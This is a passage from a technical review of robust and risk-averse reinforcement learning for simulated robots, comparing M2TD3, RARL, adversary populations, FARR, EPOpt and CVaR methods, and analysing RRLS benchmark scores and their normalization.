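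A single guess at the worst-case parameters can get stuck, and the worst case can change during training. On HalfCheetah, the worst friction value moved among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0. M2TD3 therefore keeps five guesses and trains against the worst of them. It replaces a guess with a random one if the guess comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. In a test with a pendulum of unknown mass, the worst-case score was 577 with one guess, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

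Training both sides at once is also meant to avoid a problem with taking turns. Tanabe and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which one player picks x to maximize, and the other picks y to minimize,

y² − x² + cxy.

The solution is x = y = 0. If the players take turns and each jumps to its best reply, they set x = cy/2 and then y = −cx/2. With c = 4 and y = 1 at the start, x becomes 2, y becomes −4, x becomes −8, and the values keep growing in magnitude. If both players instead take small steps at the same time, x and y spiral in to zero. RARL doesn't train either network all the way to its best reply, so the example exaggerates its problem, but each network still has to learn while the other changes.

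The researchers compared M2TD3 with domain randomization and RARL on 19 tasks with one to three varying parameters. They trained each method ten times per task and tested it at ten values of each parameter, with 30 episodes at each test point. Domain randomization used TD3. RARL used DDPG, and its opponent set the simulator parameters instead of applying forces, so this was not quite the original method. Six of the tasks give a fair picture:

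| Task and what varied | M2TD3, worst case | DR, worst case | RARL, worst case | M2TD3, average | DR, average | RARL, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: torso and leg mass | **4,130** | 1,640 | −1,770 | 5,440 | **6,320** | −1,000 |
| HalfCheetah: friction | 3,140 | **3,190** | −550 | 3,890 | **5,930** | −460 |
| Hopper: friction, 0.1–3.0 | **621** | 528 | 332 | **2,680** | 2,570 | 380 |
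| Hopper: friction, 0.1–2.0 | 2,880 | **3,420** | 510 | 2,960 | **3,440** | 560 |
| Pendulum: pole mass | **822** | 318 | 153 | **966** | 932 | 421 |
| Walker: friction and torso mass | **3,140** | 2,310 | 60 | **4,720** | 4,540 | 260 |

M2TD3 had a better worst-case score than domain randomization on 13 of the 19 tasks, and domain randomization had a better average on 13. This is roughly as expected, since M2TD3 trains for the worst case and domain randomization for the average. RARL did badly on both measures. A version of M2TD3 built on DDPG beat RARL in the worst case on every task, so RARL's base learner was not the only reason for its poor results. But that version beat domain randomization on only seven tasks, so much of M2TD3's success also comes from TD3.

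The two hopper rows with different friction ranges show a weakness in M2TD3. In theory, the policy that solves M2TD3's optimization problem has the best possible worst case. Yet domain randomization had a better worst case than M2TD3 on the narrower friction range, and also on a narrower version of the HalfCheetah task. Tanabe and colleagues conclude that M2TD3 had not found the best policy. When performance varies little across the uncertainty set, raising the average also raises the minimum, and the average is much easier to optimize.

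They also tested an extended M2TD3 against forces like those in RARL. After training each policy, they froze it, trained three new opponents against it, and recorded the policy's lowest score against any of them. By this measure, M2TD3 beat domain randomization on four of five tasks. On the hopper it scored 2,640 to domain randomization's 1,790, although with only five training runs the margin of error was wide. This test is harder than a fixed grid because the new opponents can learn to exploit weaknesses specific to each policy.

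### From one opponent to a population

A policy can learn to beat its opponent without becoming robust. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to walk east while an opponent supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It then leans north even when there is no wind, and a south wind may knock it over.

Making the opponent random in the usual way, by drawing each action from a bell curve around a preferred value, doesn't help much. The robot can still counteract the opponent's wind if the curve is narrow. If it is wide, gusts from the two sides average out over time, so the robot never prepares for a strong wind that keeps blowing from one side.

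Vinitsky and colleagues tested hopper policies against opponents from training runs with other random seeds. Each policy scored well against the opponent it had trained with but far worse against the others, even though these obeyed the same limits, so its high return at the end of training overstated its robustness to other opponents.

Their remedy, RAP (robustness via adversary populations), trains several opponents at once. The algorithm picks one at random at the start of each episode. After a batch of episodes, it updates the policy on the whole batch and each opponent on the episodes it took part in. The researchers don't explicitly force the opponents to differ. They rely on different starting weights, and on the fact that once the policy can beat one opponent, another can gain by attacking in some other way. With three opponents, the policies held up against opponents trained with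 other random seeds.

That result alone could mean that the three opponents were weak. The tests with changed mass and friction are better evidence, because no opponent could alter either directly. Each opponent could only add a value of at most 0.25 to a motor command whose own limit was 1. In the table, "range" is the average over a grid of mass and friction values, and "holdout" is the average over the eight tests that mix high and low friction on different body parts.

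| Robot and test | PPO | One opponent | Three opponents | Five opponents | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, range | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | **2,662** |
| Hopper, holdout | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | **1,636** |
| HalfCheetah, range | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | **6,323** | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, holdout | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | **6,406** | 3,656 |
| Ant, range | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | **6,743** |
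| Ant, holdout | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | **3,613** |

Training against a single opponent gave inconsistent results. It nearly doubled PPO's score on the hopper's holdout tests but slightly lowered it on the range, and it made almost no difference for HalfCheetah. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL did better in its original tests because its designers chose by hand where the opponent could push.

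The population clearly helped the hopper and HalfCheetah. On Ant, its advantage over a single opponent was small, and five opponents did no better than one on the holdout tests. On the hopper, the holdout score rose as the population grew to three opponents, then tended to fall. The total amount of training was the same for every population size, so each member of a larger population had fewer episodes to learn from.

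Domain randomization did best on two of the three robots, helped by training on the same ranges of mass and friction that the first test used. RAP came close on the hopper's holdout tests without ever training on changed mass or friction. Domain randomization's one loss, on HalfCheetah, disappeared once the researchers gave it a better friction range. Adversary populations therefore seem a reasonable choice when the designer doesn't know which ranges to randomize.

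Adversarial training does not necessarily protect against the worst case. In the separate hopper holdout tests, the policies trained against three opponents averaged over 2,000 on five tests but only about 600 on the other three. Domain randomization scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight. Its minimum was much higher even though it aims for a good average, probably because changing the motor commands does not reproduce every effect of uneven friction.

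Vinitsky and colleagues don't know exactly why populations help. A population may better represent an opponent that can switch between strategies, or it may raise the chance that at least one opponent is strong.

### Keeping training stable

Adversarial training can fail because one side learns much faster than the other. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how RARL's opponent can outpace the policy, causing overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Its solution is to restrain the opponent through a ratio of cost to disturbance in the objective, leaving the policy's reward unchanged. With such a ratio, the opponent benefits from doubling the disturbance only if that more than doubles the cost.

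An earlier proposal, *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), also restrains the opponent, but adjusts the restraint during training so that the task gradually becomes harder, much as automatic domain randomization widens its ranges. The method clearly beat both robust and ordinary baselines, though only on two tasks.

Taking turns also requires more training, because the policy learns nothing from the episodes that train the opponent. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that methods like ATLA need twice as many training steps. It adds that researchers had used this approach only with learners such as PPO and TRPO, which discard old experience, and proposes an alternative that can reuse it. M2TD3 already reuses old experience, but its losses on the narrow friction ranges suggest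 that efficient training doesn't guarantee a good solution.

### Impossible tasks and excess caution

A strong enough opponent can make the task impossible, and the policy then learns nothing useful. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge this danger for RARL. Tessler and colleagues suspect that it explains why their variant with occasional shoves did worse than plain DDPG at balancing a pendulum.

The obvious answer is to weaken the opponent, but with many parameters it is hard to know which combinations are too difficult. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, propose a rule that does not require the designer to know. They call a setting ξ feasible if

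max over π: J(π, ξ) ≥ λ,

that is, if some policy trained specially for that setting could earn a return of at least λ. Their method, FARR, gives the opponent a large penalty whenever it chooses an infeasible setting. The opponent then does best by choosing the hardest settings that are still possible.

For example, in a small grid world, a policy on a platform surrounded by lava has to find a hidden goal. It loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps, and it loses 15 points if it steps into the lava, which also ends the episode. An ordinary opponent hides the goal in the lava, where the policy cannot reach it without taking the 15-point penalty. Searching the platform then loses 20 points, so the policy learns to jump into the lava at once. Domain randomization produces the same behaviour, because most of the possible goal positions are in the lava. With λ = −10, FARR penalizes the opponent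 for hiding the goal in the lava, and the policy learns to search the platform.

In each round of training, FARR computes the best mixture of the opponent's existing settings, trains a new policy against that mixture, and adds a few random settings for the opponent. It also trains a specialist policy on each new setting to estimate whether the setting is feasible.

Lanier and colleagues then compared FARR with ordinary adversarial training, domain randomization and a regret-based method on HalfCheetah, the hopper and the walker. Regret is how far a policy's return falls below the best possible return in the same setting, so an opponent rewarded for regret gains little by choosing impossible tasks. The opponent chose the distribution of horizontal forces on the robot's torso, and some of the possible forces were too strong for any policy to handle. They scored each method on its worst case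 among feasible settings, using three values of λ per robot.

FARR gave robust policies throughout, while ordinary adversarial training consistently failed because its opponent chose insurmountable forces. Domain randomization and regret did well for some values of λ, such as 600 on the hopper, but left the policy vulnerable for others. The test favoured FARR because the researchers used the same λ to define the training penalty and the settings that counted in the score. FARR also needs a lot of compute, since it trains a specialist for every candidate setting. It searches for new settings at random, which gives up some of the directed search that was the original argument for using an opponent.

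Even when every task is possible, a policy can be too cautious, in some cases because the opponent in training can change the dynamics in ways the real world does not. Tanabe and colleagues tested M3DDPG, a method whose critic assumes the worst parameters again at every step. In the target y, it replaces Q(s′, π(s′), ξ) with the minimum of Q(s′, π(s′), ξ′) over all ξ′ in the uncertainty set. The DDPG version of M2TD3, which holds the parameters fixed, had a better worst-case score on 17 of the 19 tasks. Matching the opponent to the kind of change expected in use therefore matters, even if the designer only cares about the worst case.

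The other cause is the goal itself, since a policy trained for the worst dynamics may get a lower return under ordinary ones. On the HalfCheetah friction task, M2TD3 averaged about 2,000 points less than domain randomization, and its worst case was no better. Tanabe and colleagues tried a softer version that trains on a weighted mixture of the five guesses instead of only the worst. It beat the original on nine of the 19 tasks in worst-case return and on nine in average return, so it brought no clear gain on either measure.

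## The case for risk-averse training

Risk-averse training suits designers who care about bad cases but don't want one extreme case to determine the whole score. A failure that occurs once in a thousand uses gets a thousandth of the weight in an average, at most a hundredth in CVaR at 10%, and up to all of it in a worst-case score.

Rajeswaran and colleagues describe CVaR as a softer version of the worst-case goal. It is also attractive in practice because it doesn't require training a second network as an opponent.

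### An opponent with limited power

CVaR's equivalent definition, in which an opponent reweights the dynamics within a limit, can be written as a formula. Suppose setting i of the dynamics has probability pᵢ, and the policy scores zᵢ there. An opponent chooses a weight wᵢ for each setting, and

CVaRα = min over w: Σ pᵢwᵢzᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/α and Σ pᵢwᵢ = 1.

The last condition keeps the new probabilities summing to 1. The opponent does best by raising the weight of the worst setting to the cap of 1/α, then the weight of the next worst, and so on until it has no probability left to assign.

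For example, suppose a robot may have to walk on four kinds of floor:

| Floor | Score | Assumed probability | Reweighted, α = 50% | Reweighted, α = 20% | Reweighted, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 0 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Wet | 50 | 20% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Damp | 80 | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Dry | 100 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Mean score** | | **74** | **52** | **25** | **0** |

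At α = 20%, the opponent can multiply each probability by up to five. It raises the probability of icy floors from 10% to 50% and assigns the remaining 50% to wet floors, so the mean is 25. Averaging the worst 20% of cases also gives 25, because half of those cases are icy and half are wet.

This partly protects against a bad guess about the probabilities. If no floor is more than five times as common as the designer assumed, the policy's true average is at least 25. But CVaR gives no such guarantee about dynamics that the designer left out, because the opponent can't raise a probability of zero.

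The equivalence also explains why CVaR needs no opponent network. Sorting the cases by score is enough to find the opponent's best strategy. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) proves a similar equivalence for a broad class of risk measures that includes CVaR, with the reweighting applied at every step of an episode. It also presents the lack of an opponent as a main advantage.

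### EPOpt

Rajeswaran and colleagues' algorithm, EPOpt (ensemble policy optimization), applies this idea to simulated robots:

1. Draw 240 settings of the simulator parameters from the training distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each.
3. Find the return that marks off the worst fraction ε of the episodes.
4. Keep the episodes at or below that return, and discard the rest.
5. Update the policy on the episodes that remain, using one step of TRPO, then start again.

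Here ε corresponds to α. With ε = 0.1, each update uses 24 of the 240 episodes. With ε = 1, it uses all of them, so EPOpt becomes ordinary domain randomization. Comparing the two values therefore shows what training on the tail adds to randomization.

The researchers found that training was unstable with a small ε from the start. When comparing ε values, they kept ε at 1 for the first 100 updates and switched to the chosen value for the last 100. The algorithm also needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, so that the update can favour actions that did better than expected. They fitted the baseline to the worst episodes only. Without the baseline, performance fell quickly after the switch to ε = 0.1.

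They varied the hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia during training, then tested the policies on a grid of parameter values. The bottom row of the table is plain TRPO, trained only on the mean parameters:

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | **502** | **1,662** | 2,633 | 2,939 |
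| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | **2,848** | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| ε = 1 | **3,224** | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | **3,461** |
| Plain TRPO | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |

Randomization alone nearly doubled the mean return. Training on the worst tenth then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, a good trade-off for anyone worried about failures.

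The benefit did not grow steadily as ε shrank. With ε = 0.5, the 5th and 10th percentiles were lower than with plain randomization. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered the mean by a further 6% and barely changed the 5th percentile. The standard deviations describe variation across test conditions, not between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in training.

A simpler experiment varied only the torso mass. The EPOpt policy succeeded at almost every mass from 3 to 9 and lost almost no performance by having to handle them all. Another experiment fixed the mass at 6 during training and varied the other three parameters. The policy still handled a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass varied too. The researchers compared this policy only with one trained on a single setting, so the improvement may come from randomization rather than the focus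 on bad cases.

The EPOpt paper reports that its HalfCheetah policy performed well on all the models in the training distribution. It shows this result as a heat map and compares ε values numerically only on the hopper.

EPOpt can also correct a badly chosen distribution by updating it with data from the target system. In one test, the hopper's true mass and friction were very unlikely under the initial distribution. After five episodes on the target, the new policy could move forward without falling, whereas plain TRPO would have needed more than 20,000 episodes to do as well from scratch. This kind of transfer requires further training, but running five episodes on a real robot may be practical.

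### Chance and unknown dynamics

A policy can face two kinds of risk. Chance may make one episode go worse than another even if the dynamics are known exactly, and the designer may not know which dynamics the robot will meet. Queeney and Benosman take ordinary averages over chance and apply risk aversion only to uncertainty about the dynamics. Much other risk-averse reinforcement learning deals with chance within a single, fixed set of dynamics.

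Training a policy to guard against chance can even make it more vulnerable to changed dynamics. Suppose a delivery robot can reach the next floor by a ramp or a lift. In the simulator, the ramp is always dry and always earns 10. The lift comes quickly half the time, earning 12, and slowly the other half, earning 6, so it averages 9. A policy trained to maximize CVaR at 50% over episodes takes the ramp, because the ramp's CVaR is 10 and the lift's is 6.

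Now suppose that the real ramp is wet on 5% of days, when the robot slides back down and earns 0. If each setting of the dynamics is scored by its average return, the CVaR at 10% is 9 for the lift and 5 for the ramp, because half of the worst tenth of days are wet. Risk aversion about the dynamics therefore favours the lift. Domain randomization would choose the ramp because it averages 9.5, and risk aversion about chance also favoured the ramp.

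This is consistent with the proof by Chow and colleagues that risk aversion over chance is equivalent to robustness against an opponent that alters the transition probabilities, because that opponent can only make existing outcomes more or less likely. In the dry simulator, the probability that the robot slides back is zero, and multiplying it by 1/α still gives zero. In many robot simulators, most of the randomness comes from the starting position and from noise added to the actions, so giving more weight to unlucky starts doesn't simulate a change in dynamics such as a heavier robot.

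EPOpt mixes the two kinds of risk because it ranks single episodes. This was probably a small problem for the hopper, since the final policy's 10th-percentile return over random starts was close to its mean return. In a task with more randomness, EPOpt could run ten episodes in each setting and rank the averages, but the same 240 episodes per update would then cover only 24 settings.

### Combining risk aversion with an opponent

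In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) object to estimating risk from sampled episodes because those episodes may never include a catastrophe. They instead use an opponent to find dangerous situations.

They trained a simulated racing car with deep Q-learning, or DQN, which estimates the return from each available action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Their network makes ten such estimates, each trained on a different random sample of past experience. They measure risk by how much the estimates disagree, and during training the driver chooses the action that maximizes

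Q(s, a) − λ × variance of the ten estimates of Q(s, a),

with λ = 0.1. The opponent has the reverse goal. It looks for actions with low returns for the driver and adds the variance term instead of subtracting it, so it seeks out situations where the estimates disagree.

The driver and the opponent take turns controlling the car, with the opponent taking one action after every ten by the driver. The opponent joins only after 550,000 training steps, because the driver failed to earn any reward when the opponent joined too early. The driver loses 2.5 points for crashing or getting stuck, far more than it can earn from one step of good driving.

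The researchers tested six training methods with no interference, with random actions in place of one in ten, and with a trained opponent. The table gives each method's best average penalty per episode, where values closer to zero are better:

| Training | No interference | Random actions | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten estimates | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
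| Ten estimates, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten estimates, opponent | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten estimates, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten estimates, opponent, risk term | **−0.08** | **−0.1** | **−0.1** |

The car trained with both the opponent and the risk term got about one penalty in 25 episodes, even against a trained opponent, while plain DQN got more than one per episode. Adding the risk term to training with random actions hardly helped against the opponent, but adding it to training with an opponent reduced the average penalty from 1.0 to 0.1. The combination therefore worked much better than either part alone, at least on this track.

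It is less clear that risk aversion in the CVaR sense explains the improvement. The ten estimates differ partly because data is limited. If an action leads to a crash half the time, the estimates can eventually converge on its average return, and the variance term will then no longer penalize the risk of a crash. The variance term also penalizes disagreement about how good an outcome will be, whereas CVaR depends only on the worst outcomes.

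The driver uses the risk term to choose actions only during training. In the tests, it picks the action with the highest average estimate. The risk term may therefore work mainly by changing which situations the driver encounters in training.

The tests show that the method can withstand interference with the controls, including by an opponent. They did not change the car's mass or the road's friction, so they give only indirect evidence about transfer to different dynamics.

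### Discarded data and noisy estimates

The main practical objection to CVaR is that it wastes data. EPOpt with ε = 0.1 runs 240 episodes and learns from 24. If the returns are equally spread out, the average of 24 episodes is about three times as noisy as the average of 240. A smaller ε makes both problems worse, which may be one reason ε = 0.05 was no better than 0.1 for the hopper.

Rare dynamics add to the problem. A combination of parameters that occurs once in a thousand draws has only a 21% chance of appearing among 240 episodes, so most updates would not include it.

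One solution is to sample bad cases more often. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses a sampler that draws each episode's conditions to match the tail of the returns. In the ideal case, all 240 episodes would come from the worst tenth of the dynamics and none would be wasted. The sampler has to learn which conditions are bad, and the update must correct for how often the sampler chose them. The gain also depends on how strongly the conditions affect the return. If bad episodes are mostly due to chance, choosing different dynamics won't produce many more of them.

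A sampler of this kind resembles the opponent in adversarial training, since both select dynamics where the policy does badly. But the sampler only makes estimating CVaR more efficient. It doesn't change the objective, where a very rare setting still has a weight of at most 1/α times its probability.

Another approach is to learn something from the good episodes. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable part, because a policy often needs to be cautious in only some situations. A robot might have to slow down near a ledge, for instance, but can walk normally elsewhere. It can learn the normal behaviour from all the data.

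Some risk measures, such as expectiles and the Wang transform, put extra weight on bad outcomes without discarding the episodes that went well.

### Blindness to success

Early in training, ignoring good episodes can stop a policy from learning. The basic CVaR update gives each of the worst episodes a weight of R − q, where R is the episode's return and q is the cutoff return for this group. If all these episodes have the same return, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change.

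Suppose a robot earns 100 for opening a door and 0 for failing, and it currently fails in 60% of episodes. With 240 episodes and α = 10%, the algorithm uses only the worst 24. These are almost certain to be all failures, so the update is zero. The algorithm discards all of the roughly 96 episodes in which the robot opened the door.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* calls this "blindness to success" and proves that the probability of escaping it falls exponentially with β − α, where β is the share of episodes that have the same low return. In the door example, if only 12% of episodes failed, about one batch in seven would contain fewer than 24 failures. The worst 24 episodes in that batch would then include at least one success, and learning could resume. At a failure rate of 60%, a batch would essentially never contain so few failures.

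EPOpt's simple remedy is a warm-up with ε set to 1, so that the policy learns from successes as well as failures. Once the policy has some basic competence, training switches to the worst-performing trajectories. The designer has to judge how long the warm-up should last, because a policy that still fails most of the time when the warm-up ends can get stuck anyway. This may be why EPOpt mostly failed when Packer and colleagues combined it with A2C, though they did not test that explanation.

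*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) proposes a remedy that continues throughout training. It supplements the CVaR update with a term that aims to raise quantiles of the return and can learn from every episode, including the good ones. The method learned much more efficiently than the plain CVaR update and consistently beat other existing methods. Like the 2024 mixture method, it succeeded on tasks where risk-averse behaviour is easy to verify. These results are good evidence that the training problem is solvable, but they don't show how well the policies would handle a heavier robot or a slicker floor.

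### Missing from the main benchmarks

None of the main comparisons in RRLS, Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib includes a policy trained to maximize CVaR. In RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues compare plain TD3 with domain randomization, RARL, NR-MDP and M2TD3. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) test ten algorithms and mention CVaR only as a possible way to score them. Chen and colleagues' main comparison in RobustRLlib covers 14 robust methods, none of which uses CVaR. They separately test a risk-averse method, RAMU-PPO, on a humanoid and a robot arm, but it uses the Wang transform instead of CVaR.

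Zouitine and colleagues say they left out robust and risk-averse algorithms that train only on the nominal dynamics because these cannot learn from the rest of the uncertainty set and so perform worse. That is a reasonable basis for excluding some risk-averse methods, but not EPOpt, which trains on dynamics drawn from the whole training distribution.

EPOpt would be harder to add to RRLS because it has to rank complete episodes from the current policy, whereas TD3, the base learner in RRLS, learns from individual stored steps. EPOpt would fit more easily into RobustRLlib, alongside the methods built on PPO and TRPO.

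Most of the evidence for CVaR comes from papers that propose a CVaR method, and the researchers proposing it also chose the tasks and settings. Packer and colleagues' comparison is a useful exception because they tested other people's algorithms. The success of EPOpt, the CVaR method they tested, depended heavily on the base learner, so a benchmark would need to test CVaR training with more than one.

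## Does the average or the worst case decide the winner?

In the RRLS benchmark, the winner depends on the score. Domain randomization has the best average score and M2TD3 has the best worst-case score, so each wins on the quantity it is designed to maximize. Gu and colleagues described RRLS in early 2025 as the only benchmark designed specifically to evaluate robustness. It is a good starting point because all its methods share a base learner and a set of test dynamics. But the evidence for domain randomization's win is stronger than the evidence for M2TD3's, and later results on the same robots suggest that one policy can do well on both scores.

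### How RRLS tests a policy

RRLS has six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Ant (a four-legged robot), HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker have to move forward. HumanoidStandup has to get up from the floor and stay up, and InvertedPendulum has to balance a pole on a cart. Zouitine and colleagues report results for every task except the pendulum, using the sets in which three parameters vary:

| Robot | What varies | Ranges | Defaults |
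|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Mass of torso, front left leg, front right leg | 0.1–3, 0.01–3, 0.01–3 | 0.33, 0.04, 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah | Friction, mass of torso, back thigh | 0.1–4, 0.1–7, 0.1–3 | 0.4, 6.36, 1.53 |
| Hopper | Friction, mass of torso, thigh | 0.1–3, 0.1–3, 0.1–4 | 1.00, 3.53, 3.93 |
| HumanoidStandup | Mass of torso, right foot, left thigh | 0.1–16, 0.1–5, 0.1–8 | 8.32, 1.77, 4.53 |
| Walker | Friction, mass of torso, thigh | 0.1–4, 0.1–5, 0.1–6 | 0.7, 3.53, 3.93 |

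These sets are wide. At one corner of Ant's set, one front leg weighs 300 times as much as the other. The ranges come from the experiments in the M2TD3 paper, and RRLS uses the original M2TD3 code. This may give M2TD3 a slight advantage.

The researchers trained five methods, all built on TD3 with the same network sizes, for five million steps with ten seeds. They ran each policy for five episodes at each of 1,000 points on a uniform mesh over the set, keeping the dynamics fixed within each episode.

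The methods differed in which dynamics they trained on. Domain randomization sampled the whole set, and the opponents in M2TD3 and RARL could choose any setting in it. In this comparison, RARL's opponent set the simulator parameters at every time step instead of pushing the robot. TD3 and NR-MDP trained only with the default parameters, although NR-MDP's opponent controlled a share of the motor commands. NR-MDP was therefore the only robust method that never trained with changed masses or friction.

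### Two scores, two winners

The normalized worst-case scores, with standard deviations over the ten seeds, were:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | **1.00 ± 0.27** | 1.00 ± 0.16 | **1.00 ± 0.65** | **1.00 ± 3.32** | **1.00 ± 0.63** | **1.00** |
| DR | 0.06 ± 0.16 | **1.07 ± 0.36** | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 0.04 ± 4.10 | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 0.52 |
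| RARL | 0.44 ± 0.30 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.44 ± 2.94 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.33 |
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.34 | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.21 | 0.00 ± 2.27 | 0.00 ± 0.10 | 0.00 |
| NR-MDP | −0.25 ± 0.10 | −0.10 ± 0.24 | −0.31 ± 0.40 | −2.22 ± 1.51 | −0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.58 |

The normalized average scores were:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
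| DR | **1.65 ± 0.05** | **2.31 ± 0.27** | **2.08 ± 0.49** | **1.15 ± 2.47** | **1.22 ± 0.34** | **1.68** |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 0.11 | 1.00 ± 0.19 | 1.00 ± 0.55 | 1.00 ± 1.43 | 1.00 ± 0.65 | 1.00 |
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.49 | 0.00 ± 0.22 | 0.00 ± 0.83 | 0.00 ± 1.36 | 0.00 ± 0.51 | 0.00 |
| RARL | 0.69 ± 0.13 | −1.30 ± 0.54 | −0.99 ± 0.11 | 0.47 ± 1.92 | −0.35 ± 0.83 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | 0.44 ± 0.03 | −0.58 ± 0.17 | −0.85 ± 0.00 | −0.83 ± 0.24 | −1.08 ± 0.01 | −0.58 |

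Domain randomization beats M2TD3 on average for all five robots, but M2TD3 has the better worst case on every robot except HalfCheetah. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that caution is less useful for HalfCheetah because that robot stays balanced even when its mass or friction changes.

The average and worst-case scores differ most on Ant. Domain randomization had a higher average raw return than M2TD3 (7,501 against 5,577) but a much lower worst-case return (20 against 2,323). Domain randomization is therefore the better choice for an engineer who expects typical dynamics from this set, and M2TD3 for one who needs the robot to keep moving under all of them. Neither table gives the mean over, say, the worst hundred points, so a risk-averse designer can't tell which policy to choose.

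Both methods also trained on exactly the set that the test covered, which is ideal. Hamed and colleagues found that widening the training ranges did not steadily improve transfer and sometimes made it worse. Domain randomization's lead might therefore shrink if the designer had to guess the ranges.

RARL has the same goal as M2TD3, over the same set, but its mean worst-case score is lower than domain randomization's. The RRLS paper's text contradicts its table on the individual robots. According to the text, RARL beats domain randomization on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. In the table, domain randomization wins on those three and RARL wins on Ant and HumanoidStandup. The raw scores match the table.

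RARL's weakness probably comes from unstable training, which Tanabe and colleagues expected because its critic, unlike M2TD3's, does not receive the simulator parameters. The returns the critic has to predict therefore keep shifting as the opponent changes those parameters. Both methods try to maximize the worst-case score but finish 0.67 apart on it, so knowing that a method is adversarial is not enough to predict how well it will do in the worst case.

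### How normalization changes the size of a lead

These scores set TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1, so one unit equals the gap in raw return between the two methods. In the worst-case test, that gap is 204 points on Hopper and 2,100 on Walker, so a 100-point improvement raises the score about ten times as much on Hopper.

A gap that is small compared with the usual variation in returns inflates every other score. On HumanoidStandup, the worst-case returns were 64,577 for TD3, 71,901 for M2TD3 and 48,318 for NR-MDP. NR-MDP's normalized score is

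(48,318 − 64,577) / |71,901 − 64,577| = −16,259 / 7,324 = −2.22.

On this robot, NR-MDP's return was 25% below TD3's, but its normalized score is −2.22 because M2TD3 improved on TD3 by only 11%. The robot accounts for three quarters of NR-MDP's total shortfall. Without it, NR-MDP's mean would rise from −0.58 to −0.18, but it would still come last.

The scores also depend on the choice of M2TD3 as the upper reference. With that choice, M2TD3's mean worst-case score is about twice domain randomization's. If domain randomization's score defined 1 instead, the same raw returns would give M2TD3 a mean of 8.9, because domain randomization barely improves on TD3 on Ant and HumanoidStandup.

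The two tables also use different units, so domain randomization's lead of 0.68 on the average score is not necessarily larger than M2TD3's lead of 0.48 on the worst-case score.

### Which leads are clear

Domain randomization's worst-case score on HumanoidStandup is 0.04 ± 4.10, and M2TD3's is 1.00 ± 3.32. With ten seeds, the standard error of each mean is its standard deviation divided by √10. M2TD3's lead of 0.96 then has a standard error of 1.67, so the data cannot show which method is better. The same calculation for every robot gives:

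| Robot | M2TD3's lead over DR, worst case | DR's lead over M2TD3, average |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | **0.94 ± 0.10** | **0.65 ± 0.04** |
| HalfCheetah | −0.07 ± 0.12 | **1.31 ± 0.10** |
| Hopper | 0.14 ± 0.33 | **1.08 ± 0.23** |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.96 ± 1.67 | 0.15 ± 0.90 |
| Walker | 0.43 ± 0.23 | 0.22 ± 0.23 |

Bold marks leads that exceed two standard errors. Domain randomization has a clearly better average on three robots. M2TD3 has a clearly better worst case only on Ant, though its worst-case lead on Walker is suggestive.

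Earlier runs of both methods by Tanabe and colleagues, on three-parameter versions of these tasks, give some further support. M2TD3 again had the better worst case on every robot except HalfCheetah, and domain randomization had the better average on every robot except HumanoidStandup. The order of the two methods matched RRLS in nine of ten comparisons, but the returns could be very different. For example, M2TD3's worst-case return on Ant was about 100 in the earlier runs and 2,323 in RRLS.

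### Opponents that change the dynamics during an episode

The RRLS mesh keeps the dynamics fixed for a whole episode. Many adversarial methods instead train against an opponent that can choose new dynamics at every step. For such an opponent, the value of a state s satisfies

v(s) = max over a: min over ξ in U: [ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] ],

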